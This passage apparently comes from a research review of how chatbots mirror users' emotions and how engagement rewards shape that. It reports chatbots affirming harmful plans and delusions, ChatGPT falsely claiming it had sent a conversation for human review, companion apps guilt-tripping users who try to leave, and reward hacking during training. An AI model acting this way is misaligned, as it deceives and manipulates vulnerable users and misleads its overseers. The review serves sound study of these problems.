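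Comparing the two scores directly wouldn't fully solve the problem. The classifier's score measures its confidence that an emotion is present, so a plain "I'm a bit annoyed" might score higher than a chilling threat. Measuring overshoot would require ratings of intensity, preferably from people who don't know whether the user or the chatbot wrote each message.

The chatbots' replies to harmful content in the screenshots are more concerning. Chu and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation tool to find spikes in users' sexual, violent, harassing or self-harm language, and had GPT-4.1 sort the chatbots' replies. The chatbots played along with roughly 60% to 70% of sexual and violent spikes and about 45% of harassment spikes, and they rarely refused. These percentages are approximate, since GPT-4.1 agreed with human labels only 61% of the time.

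A chatbot can play along with a user without sharing the user's feelings. In one role-play, a user claims to have murdered the character's family, and the character calls the user a monster. In a much more serious exchange, a user writes that they will try to end their life that night, and the chatbot answers "Goodbye". That reply expresses hardly any emotion, so a test of emotional matching could miss it.

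The chatbot's language also sometimes turned violent before the user's did. Over the first four turns, Chu and colleagues counted 1,909 first spikes in violent language from chatbots and 1,476 from users, so in hundreds of conversations the chatbot's language must have crossed the threshold when the user's had not yet. This looks a little like overshoot, but a screenshot may leave out what the user wrote earlier, and some characters are meant to be violent.

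### Who follows whom on painful topics

An experiment with GPT-4 avoids the problem of users choosing what to share. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, asked 334 American adults to have three conversations of about five minutes each on randomly assigned topics, from gratitude to depression. Another copy of GPT-4 rated the sentiment of each side from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Across whole conversations, the relationship was approximately

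chatbot's sentiment = 3.90 + 0.59 × user's sentiment

A gloomy user scoring 2 would get a chatbot scoring about 5.1, and a cheerful user scoring 8 would get one scoring about 8.6. The chatbot followed the user's mood quite closely but was more positive than almost all users. These results show both effects from the earlier equations, a strong g and a b shifted towards cheerfulness.

The slope is steeper than those from Reddit, partly because a rating of a whole conversation is less noisy than a score for one message. From one turn to the next, the user's effect on the chatbot was 0.35, similar to the Reddit slopes for joy and love. The chatbot's effect on the user was also 0.35, and the user's own previous sentiment had an effect of 0.21.

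In the earlier model, distress grows only if p + h·g is greater than 1. These figures put p at 0.21 and h at 0.35, so even perfect mirroring (g = 1) would give only 0.56, and a bad mood would fade quickly. This is a rough estimate. Noise in the ratings makes it too low, and an average over 334 people could hide a few who react very differently. Still, it would have to be far too low for the typical participant to have been at risk of escalation.

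On negative topics, both the user's and the chatbot's sentiment became more positive during the conversation, and the chatbot seemed to have more influence. Its previous message accounted for 68.6% of the explained variation in the user's sentiment, compared with 46.1% on positive topics. Heffner and colleagues also report that the user's share of the explained variation in the chatbot's sentiment fell as topics became more negative. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the chatbot followed users less, because the size of the user's effect on the chatbot grew slightly as topics became more negative by their own ranking.

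The chatbot may not have caused all of the improvement. The first message on the topic of depression had to describe a time when the participant felt very low, so later messages were likely to be less bleak. Likewise, participants' messages on positive topics gradually became less positive, although the chatbot's sentiment stayed about the same. A comparison group of 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics and reported less happiness afterwards, particularly on negative topics. But they wrote only one entry per topic, so their entries can't show how a second or third message would have sounded without a chatbot.

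*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly -- Until It Does Not* (2025) also found that GPT-4 tended not to answer negatively. A third of the 156 test prompts were worded negatively, but GPT-4 rated only 21 of its own replies as negative. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the negative prompts alone, but in all of them most replies were neutral or positive. Negatively worded questions are also a weak substitute for messages from upset people.

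### Caring replies to risky plans

Companion apps may behave differently from GPT-4, because their developers design them for closeness. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika in its boyfriend and girlfriend modes. A language model played nine users who had depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress or an eating disorder, or who belonged to the misogynistic "incel" community. The 1,674 exchanges covered 25 scenarios, most of them designed to bring up something risky.

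Replika expressed a much narrower range of emotions than the simulated users did. Curiosity was the main emotion in 39.8% of its replies and caring in 20.7%, while anger, disgust and nervousness each appeared in fewer than 1%. A fixed, caring tone fits these results better than close mirroring, which would have produced a range about as wide as the users'.

Juneja and Lomidze nevertheless classed 90.9% of Replika's replies as "supportive reinforcement and mirroring", meaning that Replika affirmed or echoed what the user had said, which doesn't require matching the user's emotion. The distinction matters because the harm came mainly from affirming plans. Overall, 15.2% of replies were harmful, compared with 71.8% of supportive replies to simulated users who expressed a risky intention. After one simulated user planned to go a whole day without eating, Replika promised its support "no matter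 what". None of the replies in the four scenarios written for anxious users were harmful.

A repeat of the test on Character.AI found harmful replies in 35.7% of exchanges, again with a narrow emotional range. Both tests show that a chatbot can support a dangerous plan in a gentle tone, but the scenarios were meant to provoke bad replies, so these rates don't describe ordinary use.

### Arousal and drift in longer conversations

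Sentiment scores measure only valence, so they can't distinguish a user who has calmed down from one who has become excited. *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (2026) measured both valence and arousal in synthetic cognitive behavioural therapy sessions and in records of real ones. Valence rose in both, but arousal fell steadily in the real sessions and drifted upwards in the synthetic ones, which relied more on mirroring the user's language.

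A cheerful but overexcited chatbot might produce this pattern, and a study that measured only sentiment would count it as a success. However, the synthetic sessions lasted ten turns and the real ones sixty. Some real clients may also become more agitated at first, as they begin to describe a problem. Comparing the first ten turns of each would be fairer.

A chatbot's tone may also change over a conversation for reasons unrelated to the user's mood. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) gives emotion scores for six models early and late in conversations. The score for a neutral tone fell from 0.57 to 0.46 for Claude Haiku and from 0.41 to 0.23 for Gemini Flash Lite, but rose from 0.66 to 0.79 for Grok 4.1. Nervousness stayed below 0.01 for all six. So if a chatbot sounds more emotional after an hour with an upset user, a researcher would need to check whether the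 same happens with a calm user.

Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, propose a way to detect escalation in children's chatbots as it happens. Their method uses the probabilities a language model assigns to possible words to estimate how each reply shifts the dialogue's emotional state. They argue that replies can gradually increase distress without containing anything a toxicity filter would catch. The method could help a company find worrying conversations, but a shift in the text is only indirect evidence of what a child feels.

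The largest gap is in research on long conversations with real users, which is scarce outside special cases such as the chat logs of delusional users. The models in these studies are also older than the current leading ones, and the newer models may mirror users' emotions more or less.

### What users mean by an amplifier

People in romantic relationships with chatbots describe much stronger effects than these measurements show. In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a companion chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state its user brings to it, for better or worse. They base this on more than 62 hours of interviews with 30 people, mostly young women, whom they recruited through the Chinese social media platform rednote. They didn't measure emotions in chat logs, and they interviewed only people whose relationships were continuing, so the sample excludes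 anyone who had left in distress.

Some of Pang and colleagues' cases don't fit the ordinary meaning of amplification. One woman started using a chatbot to cope with a violent former partner. She said she had been irritable and heartbroken and had even contemplated suicide, but became calm at work and "extremely confident and sunny". They count this as amplification of strengths she already had, but her distress had shrunk. If becoming calmer and becoming more dependent both count as amplification, it is hard to imagine a result that would disprove the theory.

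The interviews are more useful for showing how users create a match themselves. Many users write detailed instructions for their companion's personality. One participant compared herself to a film director and said she edited or regenerated any reply that didn't suit the story. A chatbot can appear to follow a user's feelings closely because the user has edited or discarded the replies that didn't. Chu and colleagues' screenshots may contain replies chosen this way.

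### What changes when a chatbot knows the user

A company can also give the chatbot information about its user. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, tested the effect of this on nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered the same question with and without a short profile of an invented user, which included details such as age, education and personality. Another language model judged which reply showed more of a given quality. If the profile made no difference, the judge would pick the personalised reply half the time.

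| Quality | Personalised reply shows more: personal advice | Personalised reply shows more: judging who was at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

Models given a user profile were more validating but less likely to accept how users described their problems when asking for advice. Kelley and Riedl suggest that the profile gave the models information they could use to explain the problem differently. In debates, however, personalised replies were more open to the user's opinion than unpersonalised ones about 70% of the time.

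A remembered profile can make a chatbot both warmer and more willing to question a user. These results are more mixed than those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment, in which a profile increased inappropriate agreement. That experiment had seemed to suggest that chatbots become generally more sycophantic when they know their users.

They provide little evidence about mirroring, because the profiles described lasting traits and not the user's current mood. A chatbot could use a profile to validate everyone more, whether they were furious or content. A better test would give a chatbot a history of the user's moods, then check whether its tone followed the current message more closely or kept reflecting an earlier mood.

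### Imitation of people as a rival explanation

Chu and colleagues call this emotional entanglement an "inevitable byproduct" of training on human preferences. No study in this section, including theirs, can show that, because none compared a chatbot trained on satisfaction signals with an otherwise identical one trained without them.

A chatbot could learn to mirror emotions by imitating human writing, without any reward. People usually answer good news with delight and bad news with sympathy, so a model that predicts human conversation well will learn to do the same. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that Claude learned its internal patterns for emotions in pretraining, and that later training changed when they become active.

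The best evidence for this explanation concerns writing style. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models replace one speaker's later turns in conversations from films, radio interviews and everyday dialogues. Half were base models, which had only been pretrained, and half were versions of the same models trained to follow instructions. The researchers compared each reply with the preceding message on length, common function words, names and vocabulary. They used the human speaker's original reply to measure how much a person would have adapted.

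Models often matched the other speaker more closely than the human had, and base models generally did so more than the trained versions. The main exception was names, which the trained models repeated more often. Models can therefore match style closely without reward training, and later training can weaken the match. But matching a user's style doesn't require matching their emotion, since a chatbot could answer a terse, angry user in short sentences and still sound calm.

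Sofroniew and colleagues measured Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal emotion patterns just before a reply, both in the base model and after all its later training. The finished model showed more activity for restrained emotions such as "reflective" and "gloomy", and less for outwardly expressive ones such as "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". When a user praised the model extravagantly, the base model's reply sounded flattered, while the finished model's reply expressed a bit of discomfort with such praise.

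Sofroniew and colleagues also found that later training had much the same effect on neutral and emotionally charged prompts, with a correlation of 0.90 between the changes. In the equations, that looks mostly like a shift in b, this time away from cheerfulness. The result doesn't measure g directly, and the researchers didn't isolate the effect of any one reward.

They also examined which emotions the model associates with a reply when the other speaker feels a certain way. Anger in the other speaker was closest to feeling sorry, guilty and docile. Fear was closest to "valiant", but also fairly close to "paranoid" and "afraid". Nervousness was closest to "impatient" and "irritated", which could make a nervous person feel worse. Overall, the valence of the other speaker's emotion was not meaningfully associated with the valence of the reaction. Claude seems to have learned a variety of human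 reactions, including but not limited to matching.

Results from one model may not apply to another. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that instruction training made emotion patterns much more distinct in a small Llama model, slightly more distinct in a larger one, and no more distinct in a Mistral model.

Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot wouldn't be enough to identify the effect of satisfaction signals, because several kinds of training separate the two. Researchers would need to measure g after each stage, as in this invented example:

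| Version of the same model | Strength of mirroring (g) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 |
| After learning from example answers | 0.30 |
| After reinforcement learning without a satisfaction signal | 0.25 |
| After the same reinforcement learning with the signal added | 0.40 |

The last two rows show that the satisfaction signal increased mirroring by 0.15, even though the finished chatbot mirrors less than the base model. A finished chatbot could also mirror strongly because of its pretraining, even if the reward had reduced mirroring.

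Every version of the chatbot would have to answer the same messages under the same instructions. Each message would come in calm, upset and furious forms that described the same events, so that a response to the situation couldn't be mistaken for a response to the mood. Human replies to the same messages would show how much matching is normal. Meta already had the most important versions in its experiment with hearts. Its researchers could estimate the effect on g by grouping the three chatbots' replies by the user's mood.

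## Do emotionally intense conversations last longer, and how do users fare?

A reward for session length or return visits can teach a chatbot to intensify users' feelings only if people with stronger feelings write more or come back more often. They may not, since a furious user might send forty messages or close the app after one. The most striking evidence comes from people who say that extremely long conversations with chatbots harmed them.

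### Nineteen users who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many came from a support group, and some had appeared in news stories. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. Every user showed signs of delusional thinking, such as believing that they had discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot was conscious.

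The researchers defined 28 message features and used a language model to label the messages. It labelled over 80% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, although a chart in the same paper shows over 70%. Both figures may be too high, because the category includes restating what the user has said, which any good listener does, and the model applied some labels too readily. People who checked a sample agreed with only four of the model's 13 flags for giving the user's ideas grand significance. But they agreed with 11 of 12 flags for romantic interest from the chatbot and 13 of 14 for false claims of sentience.

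Expressions of romantic interest and false claims of sentience were both associated with longer conversations. For each message, Moore and colleagues counted how many more followed in the same conversation, then compared messages with and without each feature at the same relative position, such as halfway through. On average, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long after a message of romantic interest from either side, and over 50% longer after a false claim of sentience.

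Romance may keep people writing, but people may also turn romantic because they have already been writing for hours. This method can't tell the two apart, because the number of messages left at a given percentage of the way through a conversation depends only on its total length. The comparison therefore mostly detects whether romantic messages occur in long conversations. Suppose a user discusses physics for 900 messages and the last 100 are romantic. A romantic message 95% of the way through has 50 messages after it, while a message at the same point in a 100-message chat about recipes has five. Romance would seem to predict ten times as many remaining messages, even though the conversation was already long when the romance began.

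Differences between users could also explain the pattern. One person supplied 31% of the messages, and two people supplied almost half. If their conversations were unusually long and romantic, romance would correlate with length even if it never prolonged a conversation. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that these topics could either cause heavy use or result from it.

The logs contain something like mirroring of affection. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it too. Some of this increase probably comes from role-play, in which both sides are romantic throughout.

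There is less evidence on anger and despair because Moore and colleagues did not rate how upset or agitated the messages were. They did check by hand for messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm (69) or of violence against others (82). The chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66% of cases after messages about suicide or self-harm, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 10%. It encouraged violence in a third of cases after messages about harming others, although the paper gives this figure as 17% in one passage. These percentages are uncertain because human checkers confirmed only three of ten sampled messages that the model had flagged for encouraging violence.

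The study can't show how common such conversations are, because it includes only people who reported harm and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. They also had no comparison group, so the long conversations of people who weren't harmed might contain just as much romance and flattery.

### A million words in a month

The case of Allan Brooks shows that a satisfaction signal can be a very poor measure of a conversation. Brooks, a father in Toronto with no psychiatric history according to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, came to believe in May 2025 that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Adler (2025) analysed over a million words of his transcripts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT told Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and urged him to warn government agencies about security flaws.

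Brooks kept asking whether the discovery was real, and Jutla and colleagues report that ChatGPT reassured him over fifty times. His doubt may have kept him writing as much as his excitement did. Judged by session length or return visits, he would have looked like a very satisfied user.

When Brooks tried to report the problem, ChatGPT claimed that it had sent the conversation for human review, which it could not do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team. One of its generic replies suggested giving a thumbs-down to any problematic response, although a thumbs-down applies to a single response and his complaint was about a month of them.

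### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Unlike the chat logs, experiments can show whether an emotional message makes people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye.

The researchers first tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a message saying goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and looked for replies that used emotional pressure to delay the departure. Flourish, a wellness app, never used such pressure. The other five did in 37.4% of farewells on average, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included pleading, hinting at a secret and pretending to hold the user back.

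The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and send a goodbye. Each person received one of six scripted replies at random and could stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read the goodbye and one of the replies, imagined using the app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the two experiments.

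| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

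All five appeals kept people chatting for longer. De Freitas and colleagues reported that the largest increase was 14-fold, which amounted to about 80 extra seconds and three or four extra messages.

Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. With the other appeals, people who felt angrier sent more messages and more words, but anger didn't explain how long they stayed, perhaps because they sent a quick retort and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect of any appeal. These explanations are less certain than the effect itself, because the researchers randomised the replies but not participants' feelings.

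De Freitas and colleagues also read 250 of the conversations that continued after an appeal. In about three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many participants were being polite. For example, one offered to talk again that evening after the chatbot described grabbing their arm.

The experiment is the clearest evidence that a chatbot can get users to send more messages by making them angry. But the users were angry at the chatbot, which hadn't mirrored a feeling they brought to the conversation. Mirroring someone's anger at their manager might have a different effect.

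The last column suggests that return visits would be a better signal, though not a safe one. Pleading and grabbing made people want to quit, so a company that tested for retention might well reject them. But the teasing reply kept people talking longest and didn't make them any keener to quit. In another experiment with 1,160 people, teasing worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an established relationship.

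De Freitas and colleagues didn't investigate how the apps came to use these appeals. The apps could have learned them from a reward for continued conversation, just as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye early from a reward for hearts. Developers may also have asked for clingy characters, or the models may have copied such characters from fiction. Chai had selected replies for engagement in 2023, yet it used these appeals least often of the five apps that used them. This is mild evidence that rewards aren't the whole explanation.

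### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Feeling better after a conversation is a different outcome from being better off a month later. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured both in 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to it only once.

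The researchers steered a Llama model, much as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude, to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, confided in the user and showed an interest in them. The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five versions, from strongly relationship-seeking to cold and formal, and randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or British politics.

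The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones. The first six rows use scales from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| How pleasant people felt just after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 |
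| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 (not significant) |

The friendlier versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect faded over the month. They had little or no average effect on emotional health, which covered depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05 standard deviations). A few people could still have fared much better or worse.

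In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others, but by the twentieth the gap was only four points. Most reward models learn from ratings of single conversations, which would therefore exaggerate how much people like this friendliness in the long run.

Sadness at the end of conversations grew from week to week, and it grew faster with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people go on wanting something that they enjoy less and less. They found the pattern in 23% of participants, and estimate that it would appear in one extra person for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The comparison may overstate the problem, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot and a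 little sadness would be normal. Ratings also fluctuate, so some people would fit the pattern by chance.

People found the chatbot most engaging and became most attached to it when its warmth was set to half the maximum strength, and they liked it less at full strength. A company that tuned its chatbot for engagement would probably stop at a moderate level of warmth. Kirk and colleagues also measured 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was already over halfway to the most engaging level.

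After four weeks, people who had discussed emotional topics had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who had discussed politics. But they were no worse off than people who had used the chatbot only once, while the politics group was slightly better off. The difference may therefore reflect a small benefit from discussing politics rather than any harm from discussing feelings. The comparison with single-session users is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or many.

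The trial showed no sign of steadily rising agitation. Arousal, which participants rated before and after each conversation, declined over the month with every version. However, a friendly chatbot doesn't necessarily mirror users' emotions, and few people in a general sample are in crisis on a given day. The trial also can't show whether warmth brings people back by choice, because participants talked to the chatbot on a set schedule.

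### The OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a trial of similar length with ChatGPT itself, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 adults to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice.

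Participants rated their loneliness from 1 to 4 and their emotional dependence on the chatbot from 1 to 5. Dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it. The researchers also measured compulsive use and how much participants socialised with other people.

By the end of the trial, people were on average very slightly less lonely (by 0.02 points) and socialised slightly less (also by 0.02). Everyone used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

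The differences between groups were small too. People who used the expressive voice were 0.03 points less lonely and 0.11 points less dependent than those who used text, and the neutral voice had similar effects. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent.

These figures are adjusted for how long people used the chatbot, which makes voice and text harder to compare. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. If some of the voice's effect came from this longer use, the adjustment would remove it from the figures. The apparent benefits of voice also faded among people who used the chatbot more.

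Time spent had the clearest association with poor outcomes. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended on it more and used it more compulsively, even after the researchers adjusted for starting levels. But people chose how long to talk, and someone having a bad month might both talk more and feel lonelier. The preregistered questions in a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern the effects of voice and topic.

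Fang and colleagues also asked participants how they saw the chatbot, and two of the answers relate to mirroring. People who thought the chatbot was affected by their emotions and shared them had slightly higher dependence at the end (by 0.04 for each point on that rating). People who thought it recognised their bad feelings and showed concern about them socialised slightly more with others (by 0.05). This fits the idea that sharing a feeling is riskier than acknowledging it. The evidence is weak, though, because dependent people may be more inclined to believe that a chatbot shares their feelings.

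The two trials seem to disagree about personal conversations. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who discussed emotional topics relied on the chatbot more, by 8.6 points out of 100, while in Fang and colleagues' trial, personal topics reduced dependence. The comparison groups may explain this. Kirk's comparison group debated British policy, which is unlikely to lead people to seek comfort from a chatbot. Fang's could choose their own topics, so they may well have talked about whatever was troubling them.

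### Advice that takes the user's side

Neither trial tested agreement with a user's grievance, where satisfaction and benefit seem most likely to diverge. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested such agreement in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans.

The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as a time when they had excluded somebody, and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight turns. One version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and "morally unacceptable". In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves as someone whom Reddit users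 had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a single reply that either supported or criticised them.

The table shows how ratings differed after supportive replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Real conflict | Imagined conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | +2.07 and +1.55 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −0.49 | −1.34 and −1.04 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.46 | +0.64 and +0.90 |
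| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.61 | +0.83 and +0.96 |

Cheng and colleagues also had participants write letters to the other person in the imagined conflicts. Half of those who had read a supportive reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a critical one. Writing a letter is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but participants did not send the letters.

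These are the best-controlled results on the first link of the chain because the same people gave the ratings and experienced the effects. They preferred advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship. The preference wasn't any stronger when the conflict was their own, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would predict, but a scripted reply and a live chat are hard to compare.

In one of the experiments, the researchers also varied the tone, making half the replies warm and friendly and the other half neutral and machine-like. Tone made no significant difference to whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. Making a chatbot sound less warm may therefore not reduce this effect if the chatbot still takes the user's side.

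Cheng and colleagues didn't ask participants how angry they were. Someone who feels more certain of being in the right may stay angry longer, or may feel vindicated and stop dwelling on the dispute. Participants also only stated an intention to return, after a single conversation, and Kirk and colleagues' participants found a friendly chatbot less appealing over the weeks.

The study compared two extremes, a chatbot that defended the user and one that condemned them, so some of the gap in ratings may reflect a dislike of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. They did not test a chatbot that sympathises with the user's anger and then asks how the other person might see things. People might return to that chatbot as readily as to the one that defended them.

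## Which changes to the reward could prevent the problem?

A better reward would favour replies that acknowledge a feeling without strengthening it or endorsing a harmful plan. For the user who wants to email the whole company and resign, it would score the steady reply highest, the one that says most people would be shaken and asks what the manager objected to.

Just penalizing warmth wouldn't achieve this. The steady reply is fairly warm, while "Resigning tonight is a reasonable decision" is cool in tone but endorses the plan. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, supportive advice was about as persuasive in a neutral tone as in a friendly one. Soothing and endorsing were almost uncorrelated in the replies that Chi and colleagues studied, so a reward could in principle discourage endorsing without discouraging soothing, but only if it measured the two separately.

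### Giving the signal less weight

The simplest remedy is to give the satisfaction signal less weight. Suppose that replies matching an upset user's mood score one point higher on predicted thumbs than other replies, and that no other reward distinguishes between the two. In the idealised model of RLHF with β = 2, a weight of 0.3 on predicted thumbs would raise the share of matching replies from 30% to 44%, and a weight of 0.1 would raise it to 34%. The lower weight makes the increase smaller but doesn't reverse it. Reversing it would require another reward that favours steady replies by more than the thumbs favour matching ones. A helpfulness reward may not do so, since an outraged reply and a calm one can contain the same advice.

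At Meta, cutting the weight on hearts from 0.3 to 0.1 recovered most of the lost helpfulness but none of the lost safety. Han and colleagues say predicted hearts were generally correlated positively with helpfulness and negatively with safety. A company that checked only helpfulness could therefore underestimate the harm from rewarding hearts.

A company could also count the satisfaction signal only when a reply passes a helpfulness threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1, an early goodbye scores 0.3 for helpfulness, and an outraged reply with some sound advice scores 1.1. The goodbye would get no credit for its hearts, while the outraged reply would get full credit. This would discourage shortcuts that make replies less useful, but not those that leave the advice intact. The company would also have to score each reply for both hearts and helpfulness, which Meta didn't do for ordinary users'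 messages.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making a chatbot agree with false beliefs more often. Take one message that contains a false belief, and divide the possible replies into those that agree and those that don't. Idealised RLHF multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) before rescaling. Let M₁ be the average of e^(βr) among the agreeing replies and M₀ its average among the others. Then

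new odds of agreeing = old odds × M₁/M₀

Subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every agreeing reply multiplies M₁ by e^(−βλ). The odds stay the same if this makes the two averages equal, which gives

λ = ln(M₁/M₀) / β

If M₁ is no larger than M₀, training won't increase agreement and the penalty is zero.

In the earlier example, with agreement in place of mood matching, the 30% of replies that agree earn 1, the others earn 0.5, and β is 2. A penalty of 0.5 on agreeing replies then keeps agreement at 30%. The required penalty isn't always the difference between the average rewards, though. If half the agreeing replies earned 2 and the other half earned 0, their average would still be 1, but the required penalty would be 1.16. Subtracting only 0.5 would let agreement rise to 62%, because training gives so much weight to the highest-scoring replies.

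This penalty produces the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among those that agree no more often than the starting model. It lowers the reward for every agreeing reply by the same amount, so training still favors well-written agreeing replies over badly written ones, just as it would without the penalty.

Calculating a separate penalty for each message would take too much computation at scale, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all messages that express false beliefs, set to keep average agreement constant. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar general penalty reduced sycophancy when a system picked the best of several drafts. They haven't tested their own version or checked whether it keeps more of the benefits of training than a cruder penalty.

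Even if it works, the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing. The three models that Yang and colleagues traced had become sycophantic mostly during imitation training, and this penalty would leave them that way. The penalty also relies on a detector that can recognise agreement. Users often only imply their beliefs, and it's hard to tell a neutral reply from a mildly approving one. Training could teach the chatbot to agree in ways that the detector misses.

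### What an emotional version would have to measure

An equivalent penalty for mirroring can't just count distressed replies, because mirroring depends on how the reply's tone varies with the user's. In the earlier model of people's choices, the reward for expressing an amount of distress a to a user with distress u is

reward = (α + γ·u)·a

Subtracting the mirroring term, γ·u·a, from the reward leaves α·a, which is the same for every user. But if α is negative, as it is when people generally prefer cheerful replies, training would then cause positivity drift, pushing the chatbot towards cheerfulness even with someone in a panic.

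A ceiling might work better:

penalty = λ × (a − c·u) whenever a is above c·u

If c is 0.5, a reply to a user with a distress level of 1 can express distress of up to 0.5 without penalty. In the earlier illustration of escalation, distress would shrink by 10% a turn if the chatbot stayed at this ceiling. The reward would also need to check that the reply acknowledges the feeling, since a blandly cheerful reply is always below the ceiling. It would also need a check for harmful endorsements, because a chatbot can approve of a bad plan without expressing distress.

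The penalty would need reliable measures of both intensity and arousal. The right ceiling would depend on how strongly the chatbot's tone affects the user, and researchers would have to check it against users' later messages or users' own reports of how they felt.

### Penalties that change during training

Fixed penalties don't cover shortcuts that nobody foresaw. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) tests a system that writes new penalties during training.

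1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies with their reward scores. It looks for bad habits in the replies that scored above average for their message.
2. If it finds a habit in replies to at least two different messages, and no existing rule covers it, it writes a new rule against it.
3. A smaller model checks every reply against the current rules, and each broken rule costs the reply 0.5 points.
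4. The system drops a rule once replies stop breaking it.

The researchers used this system to train a chatbot to counsel people. The reward was based on a model's predictions of which replies clinical psychologists would prefer, rather than on user satisfaction. They tested the chatbot in conversations with simulated patients, and another language model rated the conversations from 1 to 6.

| | Best score during training | Score after 200 steps |
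|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |

Without the penalties, the reward model's scores kept rising while the quality of the conversations fell. Ratings of the same conversations from two other judge models showed the same pattern. About half of the penalties' advantage late in training came from one of the five criteria, which measures whether replies sound natural rather than formulaic. The gains in clinical skill were smaller.

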